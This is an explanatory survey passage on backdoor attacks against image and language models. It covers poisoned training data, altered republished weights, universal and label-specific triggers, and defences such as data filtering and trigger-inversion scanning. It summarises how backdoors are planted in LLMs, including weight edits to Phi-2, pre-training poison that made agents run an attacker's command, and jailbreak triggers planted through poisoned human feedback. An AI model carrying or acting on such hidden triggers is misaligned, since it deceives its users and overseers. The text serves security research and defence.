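Poisoned examples also stay in the dataset, where an investigator may find them years later. Relabelled images are the easiest to recognise, and Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that data poisoning in general can't be white-box undetectable, because statistical methods can detect it. Language-model data is harder to inspect. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was ordinary-looking prose, and Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet outside data fully. A contractor avoids much of the risk of discovery by handing over the weights and keeping any altered data.

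Data contributors also have to guess how the victim will train. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the same attack had a success rate of 92.6% to 98.3% with one common optimiser and 86.3% to 91.8% with another. It also worked less well on a transformer (89.7%) than on three convolutional networks (97.4% to 99.2%). The victim's architecture mattered much more for the randomly placed patches in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, where the success rate was 45.0% on ResNet-18 and 78.4% on VGG19.

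Text planted on the web may never reach the model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) presents a method for tracing planted text through web crawling, extraction and filtering to see whether it ends up in the training data. It also points out that Wikipedia, the target in some earlier research, supplies only 0.067% of the documents in a modern pre-training collection. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. Together, these figures suggest that an attacker could alter up to about 0.004% of the collection through Wikipedia, which is far below the 0.1% in the agent experiments but more than 20 times the share that produced gibberish in the largest model.

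Finally, a contributor can test the attack only on a substitute model, and finds out whether the poisoning worked when the victim's model is finished. A contractor can test the backdoor before delivering the model, and someone with a clean model can test a trigger on their own copy as often as they like.

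## What changes when the attacker can alter and republish a pre-trained model

An attacker can also download a finished model, change its weights and publish the altered copy. This attacker starts with the same clean model as someone who searches it for inherent backdoors, and may need no inputs for the model's own task. By changing the weights, the attacker gains much of the power of a dishonest trainer, including the choice of trigger. But the attack only works if someone uses the altered copy instead of the original.

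### Two attacks from one download

Researchers have used PyTorch's VGG16 image classifier for both kinds of attack. Tao and colleagues left the model unchanged and found a patch covering 0.9% of the picture that worked on 93.82% of ImageNet's validation images. Lv, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-free Backdoor Injection Approach in Neural Networks*, altered the model so that a patch they chose, covering 6.25% of the picture, worked 99.31% of the time. On the unaltered model, their patch worked 0.11% of the time, about the rate expected by chance with 1,000 classes. The alteration reduced clean accuracy from 70.52% to 70.16%.

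Suppose a photo-sharing company sorts uploaded pictures with a VGG16 that it downloaded from PyTorch a year ago. An attacker who has the first patch can upload a picture containing it today. The second patch has no effect, because the company's weights are still the originals. If another company downloads the altered copy by mistake, the second patch works on its system almost every time. The first may well work too, since a small change to the weights probably leaves many inherent triggers in place, though neither team tested this.

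An attacker who republishes an altered model can reach only the people who use that copy, whereas one who leaves the model unchanged can reach everyone who uses the original. Republishing also leaves evidence, because anyone can compare the altered file with the original.

### Altering a model without its training data

Lv and colleagues assume that the training data is private, as it often is for models trained on patient records or financial transactions. Their attacker therefore retrains the model on unrelated data, which was a collection of celebrities' faces for the two ImageNet models. The retraining teaches the model to respond to the trigger whatever else is in the input, and to give nearly the same outputs as before when the trigger is absent.

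The experiments covered seven classifiers, five for images, one for film reviews and one for census records. Attack success rates ranged from 94.46% to 100%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.98 percentage points. Altering the larger ImageNet model, a vision transformer, took a little over an hour on one graphics card.

These success rates include inputs that the model would have assigned to the target class anyway. This hardly matters when there are many classes, but the census model has only two, based on whether somebody earns more than $50,000 a year. The clean version already assigned 59.78% of the triggered records to the target class, and the altered version assigned 98.19%. The attack is still very effective, because the trigger must have worked on at least 95% of the records that the clean version did not assign to the target class.

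An attacker without the original training data succeeds less often when the trigger is small. On CIFAR-10, a plain patch of 4 by 4 pixels worked 52.0% of the time without that data, compared with 95.3% for a BadNets attack that used it. With 8 by 8 pixels, both attacks worked more than 99% of the time. Lv and colleagues raised the rate for the small patch to 90.8% by computing its pattern from the model, but then the attacker can't choose what the trigger looks like.

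*Backdoor in Seconds* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also removes the need for retraining. It uses model editing, a group of techniques for changing particular behaviours of a trained model directly. The attack adds a small lookup table to the model. When the table detects the trigger, it replaces the model's internal description of the picture with that of a picture from the target class.

This is close to the two-network picture Gu and colleagues used to explain BadNets. An attacker who publishes their own version of a model can add a second part to it, which Gu's attacker could not do to the client's network. Guo and colleagues imagine the attacker advertising the new part as an improvement, and the part raised a vision transformer's accuracy on a set of hand-drawn sketches from 41.65% to 50.29%.

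The edited models gave the target class for 100% of triggered images, across three models and three datasets. Clean accuracy did not change when the trigger was a grey square, but it fell by up to 1.99 percentage points with a white square, because some ordinary photographs are white in the same place. This was an easy test, since the table only had to match a square that the researchers had pasted into stored images. A printed square would look different in every photograph and might not match.

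### Whether fine-tuning removes the backdoor

In both attacks, the victim uses the downloaded copy unchanged. But many users first fine-tune a pre-trained model, which changes the weights and often the list of classes. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack called NeuBA, designed for this case.

A pre-trained model turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the user trains a new last layer to turn the representation into an answer. NeuBA retrains the model to give every input with the trigger the same fixed representation. Write $h$ for the pre-trained part, $g$ for the user's last layer, $T$ for the trigger and $v$ for the fixed representation. If fine-tuning does not change $h$ too much, then for any input $x$

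$$g\big(h(T(x))\big) \approx g(v).$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $x$, so all inputs with the trigger get the same answer. This holds whatever the user's task, which is why Zhang and colleagues call the weakness "universal". The attacker cannot predict which answer it will be, because the last layer starts from random numbers. Zhang and colleagues therefore planted six triggers in each model, hoping that every class would have at least one.

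They fine-tuned two language models and two image models, each on three two-class tasks. Averaged over five runs, the attack's success rates were 91.9% to 100%, and the fine-tuned models' clean scores were at most 0.4 points below those of clean models. Four runs at 100% and one at about 60% would produce the variation behind the lowest average, so the attack seems to work almost perfectly most of the time and occasionally much less well.

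Zhang and colleagues also tested an older attack that leaves the pre-trained model unchanged and searches it for inputs that might fool whatever a user builds on it. Neither attacker knows the user's task, so the two threat models can be compared fairly directly. The search succeeded 1.0% to 30.4% of the time on the fine-tuned language models. On the image models, it succeeded less than half the time in 11 of 12 cases and 92.2% of the time in the other.

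This favours altering the weights by a wide margin, but only if the attacker can't see the fine-tuned model. If the owner publishes that model's weights, an attacker can search it directly, as Tao and colleagues did with the classifiers they downloaded.

Fine-tuning weakens NeuBA in some cases. Trigger words that also occurred in the fine-tuning data worked much less often, and less than 20% of the time in a spam detector. Larger learning rates also weakened the backdoor in one of the language models. In a version of VGG with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales values inside the network, all the triggers led to the same class on two of the three tasks, so an attacker would have had no trigger for the other class.

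Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, classify NeuBA as an attack that does not keep a high success rate after fine-tuning, which seems to contradict the figures above. The number of classes may explain part of the disagreement. Six triggers will usually cover both classes of a two-class task, but they may miss the one class out of ten that an attacker wants. In an example with CIFAR-10, none of NeuBA's fixed representations was near those of dog images.

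The two papers also differ on why backdoors fade. Wang and colleagues think that a model forgets a trigger because the trigger is absent from the fine-tuning data, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that triggers absent from the data survived best. Both could be right about their own triggers. If a rare word appears in reviews of both kinds, the model learns that the word doesn't predict the label. Every ordinary picture of the target class reinforces a trigger that resembles that class.

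Wang and colleagues use a trigger of the second kind in their own attack, TransTroj. The attacker searches for a pattern that already produces output in the clean model somewhat like the target class's, then alters the weights to strengthen the effect. This takes unlabelled public images and at most ten pictures of the target class. After fine-tuning, the success rate was nearly 100% on most of the six tasks tested. Wang and colleagues say the attacker needs no knowledge of the victim's task, but the attack can only work if the task includes the target class, so the attacker has to guess a class that the task will include.

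### BadBone and models adapted without fine-tuning

Some users adapt a model without changing its weights. In visual prompt learning, the user trains a border of coloured pixels and adds it to every picture so that the model does a new task. The user also chooses which of the model's old classes stands for each new one. This is much like adversarial reprogramming, which Cerreta and Costa's attack also resembles, except that the model's own user does it.

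Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *BadBone*, planted a backdoor that is meant to work only when an input has both the trained border and the trigger. Their attacker needs more data than the others. For CIFAR-10, they gave the attacker 25,000 images from the same collection as the victim's and 50,000 images from the model's original training set. The results for ResNet-50, one of three models they tested, were as follows.

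| Victim's new task | Attack success rate | Same trigger on a clean model | Accuracy on the new task, clean and altered model | Accuracy on ImageNet, clean and altered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 98.66% | 12.44% | 51.58%, 91.04% | 76.15%, 72.03% |
| House numbers | 99.19% | 22.96% | 57.91%, 93.16% | 76.15%, 71.90% |
| Satellite photographs | 96.92% | 10.68% | 75.68%, 95.48% | 76.15%, 72.03% |

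The altered model is much better at the new task because the attacker has already trained it on similar pictures, so a victim would probably be pleased with it. But it loses about four points of accuracy on ImageNet, roughly twice the largest loss in the main tests by Lv, Guo and their colleagues. A user who compared it with the original on ImageNet could notice the difference. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* is therefore too generous in describing the poisoned model as keeping its accuracy on the original task.

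The evidence that the trigger does nothing without the border is also weaker than it looks. Yang and colleagues report that the altered ResNet-50 misclassified 24.16% of ImageNet pictures that had the trigger but no border, exactly the same share as the clean model. But the altered model misclassified about 28% of pictures without the trigger, so if 24.16% were right, adding the trigger would have improved its accuracy. The 24.16% is probably a mistake. Separately, the altered model assigned 0.10% of the triggered pictures to the target class, as expected if the trigger were inactive.

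The attacker's data doesn't have to match the victim's exactly. When the researchers attacked a smaller model using pictures from a different collection with similar classes, the attack succeeded 97.64% of the time, and the model was about as accurate on the new task as a clean one. When they used photographs of faces instead, the attack succeeded 79.26% of the time, but accuracy on the ten-class task was only 11.50%. A model that gave the target class for every picture would be right 10% of the time, so much of the 79.26% may come from a broken model rather than a working backdoor.

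In these tests the victim never changes the model's weights, so BadBone's backdoor does not have to survive fine-tuning. The closest test is a defence that retrains the altered model on clean ImageNet pictures, after which the attack's success rate on ResNet-50 was 99.10%. This suggests the backdoor is fairly durable, but retraining on the victim's own task could affect it differently. The attack also depends on the victim matching old classes to new ones as the model's provider recommends.

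### Small changes to language models

Tanveer (2026) tried to plant backdoors in 18 language models with 124 million to 31 billion parameters (*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*). The most striking result was in Phi-2, where changing about 5,600 of the 2.78 billion parameters (0.0002%) made the model write a fixed short marker after a trigger. The process took 332 seconds and hardly changed the model's next-word predictions on eight test prompts.

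These are mostly single runs, and they do not give attack success rates. A run counted as successful if the marker appeared anywhere in one generated text. By that standard, eight of the 18 models had a working backdoor in the main runs. Three more had one when Tanveer made larger changes or used other triggers. Some of the remaining runs were incomplete, so the failures don't show that those models are resistant.

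Tanveer did not measure clean accuracy either, but compared six altered models with their originals on the eight prompts. Only Phi-2 stayed within the study's limit for side effects. For Phi-4-mini, perplexity on the prompts rose from about 33 to nearly 10,900, so the altered model could hardly predict ordinary text, and its user would notice immediately.

Longer outputs were harder to plant. Tanveer tried to make ten of the models write text formatted as a request to run a tool, and succeeded with three, not including Phi-2. Even a well-formed request does nothing unless the surrounding software accepts it and runs the tool. The agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned during pre-training ran the attacker's command, so that experiment is better evidence of what a backdoored agent might do.

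The Phi-2 backdoor may also be fragile. Users often round a model's weights to save memory, and when Tanveer simulated one such rounding, the exact marker no longer appeared. Tanveer writes that testing is needed to determine whether the backdoor survives later fine-tuning.

### The assumptions compared

| Attack | Original training data | Retraining | Knowledge of the victim's task | Success after fine-tuning |
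|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuBA (Zhang and colleagues) | Public pre-training data | Yes | None | 91.9% to 100%, on two-class tasks |
| Data-free injection (Lv and colleagues) | None, only unrelated data | Yes | The model's existing task | Not tested |
| Model editing (Guo and colleagues) | None, only a picture of the target class | No | The target class | Main tests leave the edited model as it is |
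| TransTroj (Wang and colleagues) | None, only public images | Yes | The target class | Nearly 100% on most of six tasks |
| BadBone (Yang and colleagues) | A sample | Yes | The task, and similar pictures | Tested only with a defence that retrains the model |
| Small weight changes (Tanveer) | None | A short optimisation | None | Left open |

The two attacks with high success rates after ordinary fine-tuning both retrain the model on general data first. Model editing needs the fewest resources of the attacks in the table, but there is much less evidence that it would work after the victim fine-tunes the model. An attacker who doesn't know what the victim will do with the model therefore has fewer good options than one would expect from the high success rates.

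### Getting somebody to use the altered copy

All of these attacks need a victim to use the altered copy, and researchers describe several ways this could happen. Lv and colleagues describe an insider at a model marketplace who alters a model and puts it back. *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) suggests a website that looks like the original repository, and Wang and colleagues mention misleading web addresses. In BadBone, the attacker is a provider who advises the client on which model to use.

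The insider is the most dangerous, because the user can do everything right and still get the altered model, but very few people have that access. A look-alike site relies on users making a mistake. Guo's improved version needs neither an insider nor a mistake, and it is plausible because public repositories are full of altered copies, such as the many models that developers have built on Alibaba's Qwen. A file is therefore not suspicious just because it differs from the original. Tanveer adds that a digital fingerprint supplied with a malicious file proves only that the user received that file.

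The researchers altered the models and then acted as the victim themselves, so their experiments don't test whether anyone else would take the altered copy. The reported success rates apply only to a victim who already has it. If one user in 1,000 took the copy, a trigger with a 99% success rate would threaten 0.1% of users. A trigger found by searching the original model, with a 94% success rate, would threaten everyone who runs that model unchanged.

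These experiments show that an altered model can work as the attacker intended, but not that anyone has found one in a public repository, or how common such models might be. Help Net Security reports that security researchers have no record of BadBone in deployed systems, but BadBone is only one recent attack. The missing record is also weak evidence, because the owner of a backdoored model has little reason to investigate until somebody uses the trigger. The mismatched file that Gu and colleagues found in 2017 probably had an innocent explanation.

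Tanveer cites a precedent from 2024, when somebody planted a backdoor in xz-utils, a set of file-compression tools, after about two years of winning other people's trust. Tanveer compares those two years with the 332 seconds it took to alter Phi-2, but warns that the comparison is only illustrative. The two years went mostly into getting the altered software accepted, which the 332 seconds don't include.

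## How universal and label-specific attacks differ

Attackers who search a clean model, poison training data or republish altered weights must also choose whether the trigger should work on every class (a universal attack) or on one victim class (a label-specific attack). Researchers test the two kinds of trigger on different sets of inputs, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

### The two goals as success rates

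Write $f$ for the model, $g$ for the trigger and $y_t$ for the target class. For any other class $c$, let

$$R_c(g) = \Pr[f(g(x)) = y_t \mid y = c]$$

be the share of triggered inputs from class $c$ that the model assigns to the target. The success rate of a label-specific attack on victim class $y_v$ is simply $R_{y_v}(g)$. The success rate of a universal attack is an average over all the other classes,

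$$U(g) = \sum_{c \ne y_t} w_c\,R_c(g),$$

where $w_c$ is the share of class $c$ among the test inputs outside the target class.

The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images in each of its ten classes, so a universal trigger can be tested on 9,000 images and a label-specific trigger on 1,000. On ImageNet's validation set, the numbers are 49,950 and 50. With only 50 images, a measured rate of 94% is compatible with a true rate from about 84% to 98%, so small differences between label-specific results on ImageNet mean little.

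The average in the second formula can also hide differences between classes. A universal trigger with a rate of 90% on CIFAR-10 might work on 90% of the pictures in each class, or on every picture in eight classes and only 10% of those in the ninth. In the second case, the trigger would usually fail for an attacker who needed it to work on the ninth class.

A model with $k$ classes has $k$ universal goals, one for each target class, and $k(k-1)$ label-specific goals, one for each ordered pair of victim and target classes. A model with 10 classes therefore has 10 universal goals and 90 label-specific ones, while an ImageNet model with 1,000 classes has 1,000 universal goals and 999,000 label-specific ones. If each search for a trigger took ten minutes, an attacker would need about a week to prepare a universal trigger for every ImageNet class and 19 years to prepare a separate trigger for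 every pair.

With two classes, there are two universal goals and two label-specific goals, and the two kinds are nearly the same. Only one class is not the target, so the average has a single term and $U(g)$ equals $R_{y_v}(g)$. Tao and colleagues therefore do not distinguish the two kinds of goal for film-review classifiers, which have only the classes "positive" and "negative".

The two rates can still differ in practice if a researcher tests a universal trigger on the whole test set. If a share $\pi$ of the inputs already belong to the target class and stay there, the measured rate is

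$$\pi + (1-\pi)\,U(g).$$

When a universal attack's success rate counts inputs already in the target class, a trigger that works on 80% of the other inputs scores 82% with ten equal classes and 90% with two. With two, even a trigger that does nothing scores 50%. A label-specific attack's rate isn't inflated this way, because the victim class contains no inputs from the target class.

### Success rates on clean models

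The preprint by Tao and colleagues gives results for both universal and label-specific attacks on 20 clean CIFAR-10 models. The rates below are averages over the models for each of the 11 trigger types in the search.

| Type of trigger | Universal | Label-specific |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 88.31% | 94.52% |
| Dynamic (a patch whose pattern and position vary with the input) | 83.58% | 89.22% |
| Input-aware (marks whose shape also varies with the input) | 57.73% | 46.99% |
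| Composite (half of another image) | 99.95% | 99.96% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 31.50% | 44.50% |
| Invisible (text encoded as faint noise) | 95.53% | 91.22% |
| Blend (a faint overlay) | 86.39% | 94.67% |
| Reflection (a simulated reflection in glass) | 79.72% | 83.92% |
| SIG (faint stripes) | 68.65% | 73.45% |
| Filter (a photo filter) | 67.99% | 81.20% |
| DFST (a sunrise tint) | 89.78% | 96.64% |

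One of these figures differs from the preprint, which gives 68.31% as the label-specific average for filters. That must be a mistake, because 19 of the 20 models have a higher rate, and the 20 rates average 81.20%.

The label-specific rate is clearly higher for eight types, nearly the same for composite triggers, and lower for input-aware and invisible ones. Tao and colleagues describe the universal rate as a share of the whole test set, which includes pictures of the target class. Some universal triggers score 100%, so the team must have either counted those pictures as successes or left them out. If the team counted them, the universal rate on the other nine classes would be about 87.0% for patches and 23.9% for warping, and the true gap would be slightly wider for most types.

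There is a general reason to expect label-specific triggers to do better. Suppose an attacker has a universal trigger that works on 88% of inputs outside the target class. The attacker can use the same trigger for a label-specific attack on any of the nine victim classes, and on average it will work 88% of the time. A separate search for each victim class can only improve on this, provided that the size limit is the same and the search always finds the best trigger:

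$$\max_g \sum_{c \ne y_t} w_c\,R_c(g) \;\le\; \sum_{c \ne y_t} w_c \max_g R_c(g).$$

The argument works because Tao and colleagues do not require a label-specific trigger to leave other classes unaffected. By their definition, a trigger that makes a model classify cats as birds is just as successful if it also makes the model classify dogs as birds.

### Why the preprint also reports the opposite

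An appendix to the same preprint seems to contradict the table. It charts results for patches on the same 20 models, and the accompanying text says that almost all the universal triggers worked more than 80% of the time, while the label-specific ones generally worked less often.

The chart and the table can both be right, because they probably summarise the results differently. The chart appears to show the spread of results for all the targets and class pairs that Tao and colleagues tried on each model. According to the preprint, the table of universal rates gives only the best result for each model.

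Each label-specific rate seems to come from a single pair, though the paper does not say so. All 20 patch rates are whole multiples of 0.1%, as they would be if one pair were tested on 1,000 pictures. An average over several pairs would usually have finer fractions. The pair is presumably the best one, since its rate is higher than the best universal rate on 19 of the 20 models.

Reporting the best attempt favours whichever goal has more variable results. Suppose five universal triggers work 82%, 84%, 86%, 88% and 90% of the time, and three label-specific ones work 64%, 80% and 96% of the time. The universal triggers are better on average, at 86% against 80%, but the best label-specific trigger beats the best universal one.

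Tao and colleagues think the rates in the chart are lower because a label-specific trigger exploits the features that a model uses to distinguish the victim class from the target, and some models have learned more robust features for the pairs tested. A universal trigger exploits only the features of the target class. The researchers expect different models to learn similar spurious features for a class, which would make universal triggers more reliable.

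This may well explain why some pairs are hard, but it can't show that label-specific attacks are harder in general, because an attacker can also use a universal trigger on a single class, whatever features it exploits. If label-specific triggers did worse on average, the more likely causes are an imperfect search or an unlucky choice of pairs. The researchers tried at most five of CIFAR-10's 90 pairs, but at least five of its ten possible targets.

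How well a label-specific attack works depends on the pair of classes. Tao and colleagues searched for their raindrop-like frequency triggers on five pairs and found no successful trigger for two of them. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) reports that making a model misclassify one kind of dog as another is easier than making it misclassify perfume as a padlock.

Similarity between the classes does not reliably predict the success rate, though. Benz and colleagues tested ten pairs of ImageNet classes, and on one network the success rates ranged from 62% to 94%. The most successful pattern made the network classify photocopiers as castles. Making it classify fireboats as aircraft carriers, which look much more alike, worked 72% of the time. Each rate is probably based on only 50 images, but the photocopier pattern also did as well as any of the ten on a second network.

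An attacker who wants a particular pair therefore can't rely on the averages in the table. The best rates are the relevant ones for an attacker who only wants some damaging mistake, because that attacker can try many pairs and keep the best.

### Planting a trigger that works on only one class

An attacker who can interfere with training has a further option, which is to teach the model to ignore the trigger on every class except the victim. Reese and colleagues call this a class-conditional trigger. A global trigger, in their terms, sends any class to the target and so corresponds to a universal attack. (They also use "global" for effects that cover a whole image, such as a colour filter, which is a separate matter.)

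Their programme's evaluators planted both kinds of backdoor in image classifiers. A single model could contain up to four triggers, each with a victim and a target. Some models had two triggers for the same victim class, so a red shape on the sign led to one wrong answer and a blue shape led to another.

To make a trigger class-conditional, the evaluators added it to training images of the victim class and gave those images the target label. They also added it to images of other classes but kept the correct labels. Without this second group, the model could fit all its training examples with the simpler rule that any image with the trigger belongs to the target class.

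Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, measured what happens without the second group. Using a dataset of German road signs in 43 classes, they put a trigger on 200 images of the victim class, 0.5% of the training data, and relabelled them as the target. Classifiers trained on this data assigned 99.6% of triggered signs from the victim class to the target, but also 54.6% of triggered signs from all classes together. The second figure includes the victim class, which makes little difference with so many classes.

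An attacker who poisons a single class gets about half the effect of a universal attack without intending to. In BadNets, the sticker appeared only on stop signs during training, but it could easily have changed the model's answers for some warning signs too.

Using more poisoned images from the same class made the trigger spread only slightly further. The model classified 67.1% of all triggered signs as the target class when 2,000 poisoned images came from one class, and 95.8% when the same number came from ten classes. For a universal backdoor, variety in the poisoned images therefore matters more than their number, and an attacker doesn't need examples from all 43 classes.

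Tang and colleagues also put the trigger on random images that belonged to none of the classes. The models assigned at least 98.7% of these to the target class. This suggests that the models had learned to detect the trigger separately from the sign, much as in the two-network picture Gu and colleagues used.

They then added cover images, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. The attack images all came from one class and made up 2% of the training data.

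| Cover images, as a share of the training data | Success on the victim class | Triggered images misclassified outside the victim class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97.0% | 12.1% |
| 0.3% | 97.5% | 7.6% |
| 0.6% | 97.0% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 98.0% | 4.7% |

The smallest share is only about 40 images. In the earlier experiment, similar numbers of attack images without cover images made the model classify roughly 60% of all triggered signs as the target. A few dozen correctly labelled examples therefore remove most of the unintended effect, while barely reducing the attack's success on the victim class.

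Beyond 0.6%, more cover images hardly help. The remaining errors may not come from the backdoor, since the models misclassified about 3.5% of ordinary signs anyway. If the 4.7% includes such errors, the trigger causes only a small part of it.

### Confining a trigger on a clean model

An attacker who leaves the model unchanged has no cover images to add. Benz and colleagues found that a pattern computed for one class of a clean model also sends many images of other classes to the target, and that trying to prevent this makes the attack weaker. Their search therefore minimises a sum of two losses,

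$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{victim}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{others}}.$$

The first is small when the model assigns images of the victim class to the target, and the second is small when it keeps its original predictions for all other images. A larger $\alpha$ makes the attack more discreet but less successful. The ImageNet rates above, about 73% on the victim class and 14% to 17% on others, came from a search with $\alpha = 1$.

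Tang's poisoned models had higher success on the victim class and less effect on the others. The comparison is rough, because Benz and colleagues used faint patterns on models with 1,000 classes and counted only images classified as the target class, not other mistakes. But it makes sense that the poisoner does better, because cover images train the model to ignore the trigger on other classes, while an attacker with a clean model has to find a pattern that the model already ignores on those classes.

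Tao and colleagues measured the label-specific triggers in the table of inherent triggers only on the victim class, so some of them may also work on most other classes.

### What each goal is worth to an attacker

A universal trigger is more useful to someone who can't predict which inputs they will need to disguise. Suppose a website's classifier sorts uploaded pictures into several forbidden categories and one allowed category. Someone who wants to upload all kinds of forbidden pictures would want a single trigger that gets any of them classified as allowed. Side effects hardly matter here, because the pictures the trigger should leave alone are the allowed ones, which are already in the target class.

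Tang and colleagues give an example in which a label-specific attack is enough. A dishonest system administrator wants a face-recognition system to identify them as the chief executive when they wear a certain pair of glasses. If the backdoor is universal, the system will also identify any colleague with similar glasses as the chief executive, and somebody will soon notice. With a label-specific backdoor, the glasses work only for the administrator.

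How much side effects matter depends on whether the attacker can choose which inputs carry the trigger. An attacker who puts a sticker on one stop sign doesn't need a trigger that works only on stop signs, since no other sign has the sticker. Benz and colleagues consider a pattern that the attacker adds to every image a system receives. If the pattern turned everything into one class, an observer would immediately notice a problem. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) gives the same reason for attacking only selected classes.

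Even a trigger that is fairly well confined to its victim class can cause more unintended mistakes than intended ones, because that class is usually a small part of a system's inputs. Suppose a car's camera photographs 1,000 signs that all carry the trigger. Stop signs are the victim class and make up 50 of them, and none belong to the target class. A universal trigger that works 95% of the time changes about 950 predictions.

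A trigger with the rates that Benz and colleagues report would change how the system classifies about 37 of the stop signs and 130 to 160 of the other signs. With Tang's best rates, the system would misclassify 49 stop signs and about 45 other signs, including its ordinary errors. Only Tang's attack has much chance of going unnoticed, and it requires access to the training data.

A label-specific backdoor may also be harder to detect, since some detectors look for a trigger that works on every class. But it is less useful if the attacker's plans change. The administrator's glasses would not help an accomplice unless the attacker had planted a second backdoor for that person.

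### Other meanings of "universal"

Researchers use "universal" for several other kinds of attack, and a high success rate for one kind is little evidence of success for the others. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the word for perturbations with no chosen target, and Zhang and colleagues used it for a backdoor that works across tasks.

*Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) uses "universal" for an attack that can send any class to any other class. The attacker has a different trigger for each target class and decides which one to use after the victim has trained the model. In the terms used so far, the attacker plants a universal backdoor for every class at once. With 1,000 classes, 1,000 triggers cover all 999,000 ordered pairs of source and target class.

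The obvious way to do this is to poison some images for each class with an unrelated trigger, but that takes a lot of poisoned images. Schneider and colleagues instead give similar classes similar triggers, so that what the model learns about one trigger helps it to learn others. Their attacker can change images and labels in the training data but doesn't see the victim's model. They define the success rate as the average over all targets,

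$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} \text{ASR}_y,$$

where $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of classes and $\text{ASR}_y$ is the success rate when the attacker wants class $y$. With patches as triggers, the results were as follows.

| Classes | Poisoned images | Poisoned images per class | Success with related triggers | Success with unrelated triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 80.1% | 0.1% |
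| 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 95.5% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 8 | 95.7% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 12,000 | 6 | 99.73% | 99.98% |
| 4,000 | 12,000 | 3 | 91.75% | 0.03% |
| 6,000 | 12,000 | 2 | 47.31% | 0.02% |

Related triggers did much better than unrelated ones when there were only a few poisoned images per class, but slightly worse when there were six or more. Schneider and colleagues explain that some of their triggers are too alike for the model to distinguish, which keeps the success rate below 100% even with plenty of poisoned images.

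The paper describes the attack as controlling models with up to 6,000 classes while poisoning 0.15% of the data. "Controlling" is generous for the largest model, where the attacker gets the class they want less than half the time. That is still remarkable for two poisoned images per class, since guessing would succeed about 0.02% of the time.

With language models, "universal" can refer to the behaviour that a trigger unlocks. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes a single trigger that makes a model give harmful answers to any harmful request. The attacker plants it by poisoning human feedback, the judgements of a model's answers that developers use in later training. Such a backdoor has no victim class or target class, and two successful answers may have no words in common. A person or another model must therefore judge whether each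 answer is harmful to measure the attack's success.

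## Which defences suit which threat model

Most published defences are designed for planted backdoors. They keep attackers away from the data and weights, or they check the finished model for signs of tampering. An attacker who only searches a clean model for inherent triggers leaves no such signs, so a defence that works well against planted triggers may do nothing against inherent ones.

### Filtering data, controlling training and checking a model's origin

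A developer who fears data poisoning can filter the training data, or change the training procedure so that the model learns less from suspicious examples. In their 2025 review of 183 defence papers, Abad and colleagues found that only 33% of the defences act during training, and fewer than 5% act before it or combine several stages. Nearly 60% act on a finished model, after any poisoning has already succeeded.

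The reviewers also ran more than 3,000 experiments, with each defence at its default settings. On ImageNet, only a data filter called Metasift worked well. It kept the attack success rate at 1% or less and clean accuracy at roughly 66% to 80% on all four architectures. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, models averaged only 9% to 13% accuracy with the same filter. With a fifth of that data poisoned, triggers still worked 68% of the time. Better settings might have helped, but a developer who doesn't know whether the data is poisoned has no obvious way to choose them.

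A filter also has to catch nearly all of the poison, since one attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded with 20 relabelled images and one on language models succeeded with 250 documents. After filtering with Spectral Signatures, an older method that discards training examples with unusual internal features, attacks on CIFAR-100 still succeeded 41% of the time on average when 0.5% of the data was poisoned, and 95% of the time when 20% was.

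A client who trains the model in-house doesn't have to trust a contractor, but poisoned data can still get into the training set. For downloaded models, Reese and colleagues recommend checking where the file came from. The simplest check is to compare its digital fingerprint with one that the original developer publishes elsewhere. This detects an altered copy, but not a backdoor already in the original.

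None of these measures removes an inherent trigger. If the fingerprint matches, a trigger found on the original weights will also work on the downloaded copy. Tao and colleagues attribute inherent triggers mainly to the dataset and suggest that more varied training data may help, but they did not test this.

### Scanning a finished model

An organisation that buys a model usually can't inspect the training data, so it has to examine the model itself. It can scan for backdoors with trigger inversion by finding the smallest patch that makes the model predict each class, then comparing the patch sizes. Suppose a road-sign model has ten classes. Nine of them need patches of 80 to 120 pixels, but "speed limit" needs only 9 pixels. "Speed limit" is an outlier, so the scan reports a backdoor with that target.

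Scanning a model for backdoors can take a long time, especially if the scanner has to try every pair of classes. TrojAI, the US programme that Reese and colleagues describe, held a contest for scanning models that locate objects in photographs, with a limit of 10 minutes per model. Existing scanners took 50 hours on average. A new one, ODSCAN, concentrated on the most promising classes and image regions and finished in a few hundred seconds.

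The contests measured accuracy by the chance that a scanner gives a random backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect scanner scores 1. Reese and colleagues list results from 17 contest rounds for teams using trigger inversion, and the best score was 0.91 or higher in 15 of those rounds. Some of these detectors only analysed how the model responds to inputs, without reconstructing a trigger. The main alternative, looking for statistical oddities in the weights, is faster but much less effective on large models.

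Trigger inversion works best when the planted trigger is small and consistent. It can fail when several triggers share a target or when the trigger looks like ordinary data. Researchers in the programme also found that a poisoner can hide a planted trigger from this kind of search. If the cryptographic assumptions of Goldwasser and colleagues hold, no efficient scanner can catch every planted backdoor.

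### Why scanners raise false alarms

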